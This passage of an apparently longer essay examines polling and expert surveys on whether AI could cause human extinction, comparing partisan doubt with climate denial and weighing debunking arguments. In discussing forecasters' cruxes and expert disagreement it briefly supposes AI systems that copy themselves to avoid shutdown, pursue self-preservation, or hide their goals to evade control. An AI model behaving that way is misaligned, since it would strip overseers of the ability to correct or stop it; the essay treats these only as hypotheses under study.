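Pollsters ask about AI in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some ask about unease, for example whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Others ask whether the government should regulate AI more. A few ask whether AI could end the human race. Only the last question measures the counterpart of belief in climate change.

People can be uneasy about AI without expecting a catastrophe. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He would count as concerned in most polls, whatever he thinks about human extinction.

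Frequent AI users may fear extinction more than non-users do, yet feel less uneasy about AI in general. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. But in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, only 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next ten years, compared with 54% of non-users. The two surveys were some time apart, so this contrast is only suggestive.

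Even questions about human survival give very different results depending on their wording. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. But Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that only 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, in a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument in May and June.

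Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% could easily be concerned about it without thinking it likely, and would not be a doubter. To count doubters properly, pollsters would have to ask people for a probability.

Some answers are also shallow. In the earlier YouGov poll, 44% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Fewer than a quarter of Americans probably worry about aliens, so some people must agree readily when a pollster suggests a catastrophe.

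### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports Pew surveys in which 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, compared with a larger share of Republicans. Democrats' concern then grew steadily, while Republicans' concern fell by nine points between 2023 and June 2025, leaving the parties level.

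Opinion about human survival changed later. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would end the human race on Earth, and 46% chose one of the top two answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals and conservatives, rather than Democrats and Republicans, in 2023 and September 2026.

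The table lists these figures by date. It also includes *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A positive gap means that Democrats or liberals were more worried, or more in favour of regulation.

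| Date | Source | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 |
| 2023 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
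| October 2025 | Eom and colleagues | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| September 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | 17 |
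| September 2026 | YouGov | Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The large gaps all date from 2026, but two of them concern regulation, and answers about regulation partly reflect who was in power. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, the president was a Republican, Donald Trump. Democrats who distrust him may have said yes for that reason alone.

Trust in the government to regulate AI has shifted with the president's party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024, when a Democrat was president, to 74% in February 2026. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% to 61%. A change in how hard AI is to regulate would hardly explain why the parties moved in opposite directions, so many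 people were probably judging the administration.

The parties have also moved apart in their views of AI companies. Axios reports that in 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and that by May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. The gap for Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models, was only one point. In the same Axios Harris poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

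However, the parties still largely agree about the speed of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders describe an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, a concern shared across parties. About eight in ten thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

### Does doubt follow party?

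Since 2026, doubt about AI catastrophe has followed political lines to some extent, but much less than climate denial has. In YouGov's September poll, liberals and conservatives were 17 points apart on whether AI might end humanity. In Gallup's 2026 figures, Democrats and Republicans were 62 points apart on whether humans are the main cause of global warming. The gap between the parties over AI and survival may be smaller than 17 points, because both parties include moderates. When YouGov asked whether any technology might end the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, a gap of nine points.

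The gap over survival opened almost entirely because liberals became more concerned. From 2023 to 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives. A theory of why conservatives turn against alarming science therefore explains little of the gap.

Conservatives' lack of movement may still need explaining, since AI became far more capable over those three years and warnings about it multiplied, which might have been expected to worry everyone more. Perhaps Trump's enthusiasm for AI reassured conservatives. Or perhaps conservatives responded normally, and liberals became more worried because they associated AI with a president and a group of executives they disliked. The second explanation would mirror Merkley and Stecula's account of how Republicans became sceptical of climate change in reaction to Democrats. The polls cannot show which explanation is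 right.

The fear account does not explain the gap well, since a superhuman AI would threaten liberals and conservatives alike. As with climate change, it also fits poorly with the differences between age groups. In the Wisconsin survey, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

To tell whether ideology or identity explains doubt about AI catastrophe, researchers would need to survey the same people about their party, economic beliefs, cultural values and belief in extinction risk. No such study appears to have been published, and nobody seems to have used Kahan's scales of hierarchy and individualism to predict whether people believe AI could destroy humanity.

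The closest studies are about other worries. In October 2025, Travis M. surveyed Americans about 16 concerns over AI for a study published by Clearer Thinking. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. The statistical model explained only 8% of the differences between people, and spirituality and being a woman were the only traits that noticeably predicted concern. However, the overall score combines extinction with worries such as discrimination, so it could hide a political divide over extinction alone. The survey also came almost a year before YouGov found its 17-point gap.

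Politics seems to matter more for beliefs about AI's economic effects. In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) describes a survey by Sophie Borwein and colleagues of about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, then sorted people statistically into four groups by their beliefs. These beliefs tended to align with people's existing politics and predicted which remedies they wanted. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred to restrict it to protect jobs, while optimists preferred retraining.

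That pattern fits the ideology account, since the left and right have long disagreed about business and workers, but not about extinction. A free-market conservative already has an opinion about whether automation lowers prices, but he can't infer from free-market economics whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, has registered an experiment that should help to separate economic from cultural motives. Of 600 to 800 planned participants, some will reflect on an economic group they belong to, some on a cultural group, and the rest on neither. All will then divide $100 between four organisations that deal with different effects of AI, and answer questions about policy. The registration gives no results, and Wang does not plan to measure belief in extinction risk. There also seems to be no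 published experiment that tests the effect of party cues directly by attributing a warning about AI extinction to a Republican for some people and a Democrat for others.

### Does raising the threat raise doubt?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a warning about AI makes people dismiss the danger, as the fear account predicts. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked their own questions.

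The audience answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. In one question, participants chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded.

Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Fifty-four gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The largest shift was among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimates and none of whom lowered them.

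This is the opposite of a defensive reaction, but the audience was a poor sample for detecting one, because people who avoid frightening subjects do not usually attend talks about human extinction. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement.

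The study also had no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates after hearing him. Forty people who completed the first survey could not be matched to the second, and some of them may have skipped it because they reacted against the talk. The study is some evidence that a stark warning does not push interested listeners into doubt. It provides very little evidence about people who would never have attended, and Kestin and Soares did not ask about fear or politics.

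National polls offer a cruder test of whether greater alarm leads people to dismiss the threat. Quinnipiac ran its September survey after public warnings about rogue AI agents, and YouGov found that month that concern about extinction had risen among liberals since 2023 and held steady among conservatives. If many people had reacted to alarm with dismissal, concern should have fallen in at least one group. But averages can hide opposite reactions, and much else changed over those years.

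The proper test is a randomised experiment like those on climate change. Participants would receive warnings about AI extinction either with or without a credible remedy, and researchers would measure fear as well as belief. No published study appears to have done this.

### Does the gap widen with reasoning skill?

No study seems to have tested whether numeracy or scientific knowledge relates differently to belief that AI could cause human extinction among Democrats than among Republicans. Data on education are weak evidence at best. In the Wisconsin survey, 48% of people with no more than a high school education thought AI was very or extremely risky for society, the same share as among those with a four-year degree.

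In Kahan and colleagues' climate survey, a flat overall result like this concealed opposite trends in two cultural groups. The same could be true of AI, but Eom and colleagues report risk by party and by education separately, so readers cannot tell. They asked the same people about party and education, so they could find out by breaking down each party's answers by education. The parties were only two points apart at the time of the survey, so if education pushed the parties in opposite directions, less educated Republicans would probably have been more worried than less educated Democrats.

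Familiarity with the arguments is another rough stand-in for skill. At the Harvard event, the ten self-described experts were the only group in which nobody raised their estimate. Two of them lowered theirs, which is too few to show a trend. Someone who has already heard the case that AI could cause human extinction also has less reason to change her mind when she hears it again, whatever her politics.

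Even a clear result would be as hard to interpret as a similar result on climate change. But if party signals are starting to shape beliefs about AI, the gap between parties should appear first among people who follow political news, and pollsters could check this now.

### Does changing the remedy change belief in the danger?

The available evidence shows that Republicans like some remedies for AI risk much less than others, but not that the proposed remedy affects how dangerous they think AI is. This evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in June. The overall levels of support are probably too high, because the institute is an advocacy group and many of its questions lead people towards regulation. Comparisons between the parties are somewhat more reliable, since everyone read the same wording.

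When asked to choose between no regulation and mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the safety measures. Another question replaced the safety measures with a ban on building more powerful systems until research had shown they would be safe. Support fell to 73% among Democrats and 56% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties grew from 5 points to 17.

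That is what we would expect if conservatives dislike heavy-handed government. Solution aversion would also require them to doubt the danger because of the ban, as Republicans doubted the temperature forecast in Campbell and Kay's experiment. But the AI Policy Institute did not ask people, after they had read about the ban, how dangerous they thought AI was.

Earlier in the questionnaire, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans had agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. Many Republicans may therefore accept the problem while rejecting the strictest remedy, although the statement combined two claims, and someone who only wanted Congress to look into the matter might have agreed with it. The question also came before any mention of a ban, so dislike of a ban could not have affected the answers.

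A simple experiment could settle whether the proposed remedy affects belief in AI catastrophe. Half the participants would read that experts propose banning more powerful AI systems, and the other half that experts propose a market-based remedy, such as making companies insure themselves against disasters. All participants would then estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Kafka and colleagues' results on new issues suggest that the remedy could make a difference, but no one appears to have tested its effect on belief in extinction.

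Support for AI regulation may depend as much on who administers it as on what it involves. The institute told respondents in one question that the federal government was already working with AI companies to test advanced models before release. Under a Republican administration, 65% of Republicans supported this testing, compared with 56% of Democrats, a reversal of the usual gap. Economic ideology does not explain this well, because government testing intrudes on business whoever is president. Trust in one's own side explains it better, although the institute also stressed national security in the question, which may appeal particularly to Republicans.

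### Worried people who do little

The fear account may apply better to people who believe in the danger but do little about it. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Exactly a quarter of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who expected it thought at least two other issues mattered more.

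This looks a lot like implicatory denial. If someone sincerely thinks AI will probably kill everyone, it is odd for her to care more about the price of petrol. She may find the idea unbearable and avoid thinking about it, and her friends may help by never mentioning it, as Norgaard's neighbours in Bygdaby did with climate change.

Low salience is a simpler explanation. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Many people may never have thought about AI extinction before a pollster asked, and so would have no dread to suppress. The 25% who thought an alien invasion could wipe out humanity presumably didn't live differently because of that belief either. The poll also let people name only two issues, so someone who chose inflation and health care was not necessarily avoiding AI.

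Powerlessness could also produce the pattern. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. A voter who thinks that neither will listen may reasonably focus on other issues. This explanation is hard to separate from the fear account, because powerlessness also leads to fear control in Witte's model. But a frightened voter should avoid news about AI and dislike being reminded of it, whereas one who has merely judged that she can do nothing can read about it calmly.

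There is little sign of widespread avoidance. In Annenberg's summer survey, 76% of adults had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. The earlier YouGov poll found more concern about extinction among frequent users of AI than among people who never used it, although some non-users may be avoiding a technology that frightens them. People also state their demands openly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of respondents wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

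Americans' opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between Annenberg's two surveys. Concern about higher electricity bills probably explains more of that rise than fear of extinction does. But the rise suggests that Americans are quick to take a position on AI when it affects their own neighbourhoods, which fits low salience better than dread as an explanation for doubt about AI catastrophe.

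None of this rules out dread in a minority, since fear of AI can be as well hidden as fear of climate change. Looking for it requires a panel study, and the Annenberg survey shows that one is feasible. Its researchers re-interviewed 1,241 of the 1,330 adults from the earlier wave. They could ask such a panel about fear, attention to AI news and the probability of extinction.

### Is AI becoming a party issue?

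The conditions that preceded the partisan split over climate change are only partly in place for AI. Strict remedies already divide the parties more than mild ones do. Companies that would lose from regulation are also becoming more popular with one side, as OpenAI's reputation scores show. But Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of companies developing the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. An industry whose leaders publicly warn about their own product is unlikely to fund the kind of campaign that fossil fuel companies paid for, though others with money in AI could still do so.

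Party leaders disagree mainly about what to do. Trump has resisted a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage, an objection that someone who thinks the danger is real could also make. Some proposals still have sponsors from both parties. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons, for example, sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report safety risks.

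Many voters do not yet associate AI with either party. According to The Washington Times (2026), an NBC News poll in February and March found that 33% of voters thought both parties were inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them. In April, Fox News (2026) asked voters which party would handle AI better, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a gap within the margin of error. By late September, however, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that independents were siding with the Democrats on AI, and that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

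People who know little about a policy can also fall back on party loyalty. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey, but it is still very large for a subject on which many voters see little difference between the parties. Most people apparently answered according to which politician they preferred.

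Republican voters do not follow Trump on every AI issue, though. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans, a larger increase than among Democrats, even though Trump was promoting rapid AI development. A party leader's position may have less influence on people who expect to be harmed themselves.

A partisan split is forming over AI companies and regulation, and a smaller one has opened over whether AI could end humanity. The split over extinction has so far come from growing worry on the left. Concern among conservatives has barely changed, from 45% in 2023 to 44% in September 2026. If Republican leaders began telling their voters that the danger was invented, and they responded as they seem to have done on climate change, that figure should fall well below 45%.

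## Doubt among AI researchers, and whether its causes discredit it

Cues from politicians may sway voters who have thought little about AI, but they are a poor explanation of why experts disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares experts' guesses at p(doom), the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of modern machine learning, put it at 0% and about 50% respectively. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at almost 100%.

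These figures are guesses. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating them, and that "doom" can mean anything from extinction to the collapse of civilisation. Some of the spread could therefore come from people answering different questions, but informed people still disagree enormously when they all forecast the same event.

### Two months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record of predicting world events) discussed threats to humanity for four months. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, although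 participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the case for concern. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, so the results are better evidence about well-informed outsiders than about doubters within AI research. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Participants read background material, debated on a forum and tried to summarise one another's views in video calls. The median time spent on the project was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 hours for the concerned group.

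The forecasters predicted whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
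| AI kills more than 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

After two months, the median forecasts still differed by more than a factor of 100. Six concerned participants lowered their own forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously, not to the sceptics' arguments.

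Each group could summarise the other's main arguments, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap well. The groups largely agreed on whether AI would become powerful this century, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans, whether it would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The sceptics' main argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong in a short time. Suppose it takes five independent steps. If each has a 25% chance of happening, the chance of all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which was the sceptics' starting forecast. If each has a 75% chance, it is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, close to where the concerned group began. Disagreements about single steps can therefore multiply into a much larger disagreement about the outcome. One concerned participant replied that survival also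 requires many things to go right. The steps may also not be independent, since an AI clever enough to hide its goals would probably be good at evading control too.

The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments without real-life examples, and they expected engineers to work out how to control AI. They tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

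Few of the sceptics thought the danger was negligible. One argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same policies as a 25% chance. A sceptic like this doubts that AI will cause extinction this century but may still want governments to act.

### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their forecasts. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

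This partly follows from arithmetic. If a person's beliefs are consistent, her forecast today equals the average of the forecasts she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone whose forecast is now 0.1% can therefore see at most a one-in-ten chance that new evidence will raise it to 1%, since a tenth of 1% is already 0.1%, so she can expect to remain a sceptic without being stubborn.

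AI has since progressed faster than either side expected. In the 2022 tournament, specialists predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters said 2035, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported in July 2026 that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had perfect scores. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that then occurred.

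These errors weaken the sceptics' argument that dangerous AI could not arrive by 2100. They weaken the rest of the sceptics' case less, because both groups already expected very capable AI this century, and most questions about AI capabilities turned out to be weak cruxes. The 2023 forecasts still help explain why people disagree, but they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

### Tools and agents

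Doubt is also common among people who work in machine learning, though they have no consensus on how serious the risk is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Field also cites a much larger survey by the research project AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

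Answers in Field's survey formed two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves. Others expected advanced AI to act more like an independent agent, with a drive to preserve itself.

Many respondents did not know the arguments for concern well. About 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that intelligent systems will tend to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

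Causation could also run the other way, since someone who thinks the idea is silly has little reason to study it. Safety researchers both know the vocabulary and believe in the danger, which would create a correlation even if learning the vocabulary persuaded nobody. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project learned the arguments thoroughly and remained unconvinced.

Progress in AI has also made some of the doubts in this survey out of date. About 42% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (which Field defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research) was too far away to worry about. One wrote that language models lacked the reasoning ability to synthesise new knowledge. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that human experts had failed to prove for decades, so that reason no longer holds. A sceptic could still argue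 that an AI which proves theorems remains a controllable tool.

### Fear and professional loyalty

People who think the danger is real often suspect that expert doubt is caused by something other than evidence. Field randomly gave each of his respondents one of four texts, including a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Reading about AI risk changed few respondents' minds, so Field raises the possibility that they were defensive.

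If fear caused doubt, the vivid scenario should have increased it. Instead, concern tended to rise slightly after the readings, though the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against the fear explanation, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey and Field did not measure how frightened they were. The forecasting project is not a much better test, since its participants, like the audience at the Harvard talk, had chosen to discuss extinction.

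Field's survey provides further evidence that doubt varies with professional camp. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
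| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large, but people who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers. The sample was also small and selective. Only about one in ten people replied to Field's emails, fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, and most of the safety researchers had taken part in the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

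Belonging to a camp could also affect people's judgement even if they feel no loyalty to it. Field draws on AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which involves thinking about how very advanced systems might behave. An engineer may doubt a long theoretical argument because she has learned from her work that such arguments usually fail.

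Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This could mean that people conform to their friends, but the researchers think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence. Druckman and McGrath's objection to research on climate denial applies here too, because loyalty to peers and honest trust in them would look much the same.

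Expert knowledge may offer some protection from bias. In *Skepticism Motivated*, Carter and McKenna cite a 2016 study by Kahan and colleagues as evidence that motivated reasoning does not affect how experts judge evidence within their own fields. But it is unclear who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe. Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, argues that building AI does not make someone an expert on its safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. A sceptic could reply that the safety researchers in Field's survey knew less about some of the harder concepts in machine learning.

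### Money and regulation

Commercial interest is another possible cause of doubt. A concerned participant in the forecasting project argued that strong economic, political and academic incentives push people to develop AI whether or not they can make it safe. But that claim is about what companies do, and a company can keep developing AI even if its staff believe it is dangerous. To explain doubt, the incentives would also have to change what people believe.

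Field's survey gives little sign that commercial interest produces doubt. Industry respondents were the most inclined to call the risks overstated, but the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time. On whether the risks are overstated, their average differed from the academics' by only 0.3 points. Leaders of some AI companies have also publicly warned about their own products, which is hard to explain if commercial interest reliably produces doubt. A better study would compare researchers who do the same work but have different amounts of money at stake.

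The only evidence that experts doubt the danger because they dislike regulation, a form of solution aversion, is a single comment. Field asked respondents what they found most implausible or problematic about the text they had read. One complained that the United States was copying Europe's "incredibly stupid behavior" by restricting AI development while its enemies caught up. But respondents could raise any kind of complaint, so the answer does not show that dislike of regulation made this person doubt the danger.

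Other sceptical respondents objected to the evidence and the reasoning. Several doubted that current methods could lead to general intelligence. Others wrote that the author had extrapolated naively from a trend, or that slow harms such as rising inequality were a bigger problem than rogue AI. People do not always know why they believe something, so these answers cannot rule out hidden motives, but critics can still try to refute the objections.

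### When a cause counts against a belief

Suppose that better research showed that loyalty to a professional camp causes much of the doubt among experts. Some people would conclude that the doubt is mistaken. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, and a careful version has three steps:

1. The process that produced the belief is insensitive to the truth. The researcher would doubt AI catastrophe whether or not AI was dangerous.
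2. He has no independent evidence that is strong enough to support his doubt.
3. He should therefore become less confident in it.

Finding a cause for a belief is not enough to discredit it, because every belief has causes. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. Similarly, a researcher's career may make her doubt AI catastrophe by giving her relevant experience. Twenty years of watching AI systems fail at simple tasks is evidence, even if it is now out of date.

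Other causes have nothing to do with the truth. A student might join one laboratory instead of another because it was closer to home, then absorb its members' opinions. Carter and McKenna say philosophers are divided over such cases, with White among those who doubt that irrelevant influences are a serious problem. On the other side, Katia Vavova argues that people should lose confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. On her principle, learning that his colleagues influenced him should lower the student's confidence only if he also has reason to think they are likely to be wrong.

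The odds calculation used for Anna and Ben shows how far a successful debunking argument should move someone's estimate. Suppose that 90% of the researchers at a company would dismiss the danger whether AI were safe or deadly. The likelihood ratio of their doubt is then 90/90 = 1, so hearing it should not change an outsider's odds. An outsider who had lowered her estimate from 10% to 5% because those researchers seemed confident should therefore return to 10%. The debunking argument gives her no reason to raise it further, to 50% for example.

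The causes of the researchers' doubt also don't affect whether their arguments are sound. It is hard to kill every human being, and a researcher who is paid to say so can still be right. The salary is a reason to check the argument more carefully, but someone who can follow the argument doesn't need to rely on the researcher's honesty.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Carter and McKenna make a more ambitious claim, that motivated reasoning can make even a true belief unjustified. They imagine a student, Tim, who grows up in a household that praises climate science and disapproves of people who deny it. He accepts the evidence for human-caused warming because the people around him approve of it, and would have rejected it in a different household. His belief is true and he has good evidence for it, but they argue that he is not justified in holding it, because he accepts the evidence for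 a reason unrelated to its quality.

They compare Tim with Rae, who trusts only French mapmakers. She ignores three pieces of evidence from an Italian, then accepts the same three from a Frenchman. Her conclusion may be correct, but the way she reached it is faulty. A bad cause can therefore discredit how a person came to a belief without showing that the belief is false. Someone who doubts AI catastrophe only because his colleagues do might be in Tim's position.

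Everyone must defer to authorities on technical subjects, so one could object that Tim is being sensible. Carter and McKenna reply that this depends on why he defers. It is reasonable to trust people who are likely to be right, but not to trust people on factual matters merely because they share one's values. Carter and McKenna point out that trusting people for their values leads those on the left towards the scientific consensus on climate change but away from it on nuclear waste. In a 2011 study by Kahan and colleagues, only 20% of people on the left thought most scientists agree that safe underground disposal is possible, compared with 37% on the right. A report from the US National Academy of Sciences had concluded that most scientists did agree.

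*Due deference to denialism* (Levy 2019) is more sympathetic to people who trust their own side. Levy argues that those who reject expert views often know as much, and reason as well, as those who accept them. Everyone decides whom to believe by looking for signs that a speaker is competent and well-meaning. Once a debate becomes deeply political, making a claim can itself make the speaker look unreliable. According to *Believing to belong*, Levy's position is that denialists are no less rational than other people but have been unlucky in their sources. In the later book *Bad Beliefs*, Levy writes that his view has changed a great deal, though he sees the earlier papers as tentative steps towards it.

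Carter and McKenna would have to show that shared values are a bad guide to who is reliable, while on Levy's argument they may be a sensible clue to who means well. On either view, AI researchers are in a better position than Tim, because they can judge much of their colleagues' technical work. But skill at building AI may be a poor guide to who can predict a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody has a record of predicting one successfully.

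### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Field compares scepticism about AI safety with scepticism about climate science, which he says has delayed policy. He warns that doubt about AI safety could be catastrophic, but also that undue alarm could do harm. Yampolskiy went further in 2021, titling a paper *AI Risk Denialism*.

The word "denialism" implies that the doubters are wrong. In *The Truth About Denial* (2020), the philosopher Adrian Bardon uses "denial" to mean the emotionally motivated rejection of a claim despite strong evidence for it. By that definition, finding a motive is not enough to identify denial, because one must first show that the evidence is strong.

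In the climate case, scientists first established that the planet was warming, and that humans were the main cause, from physical evidence such as temperature records and the behaviour of greenhouse gases. Psychologists then asked why many people disagreed. The evidence for warming does not depend on any theory of climate denial.

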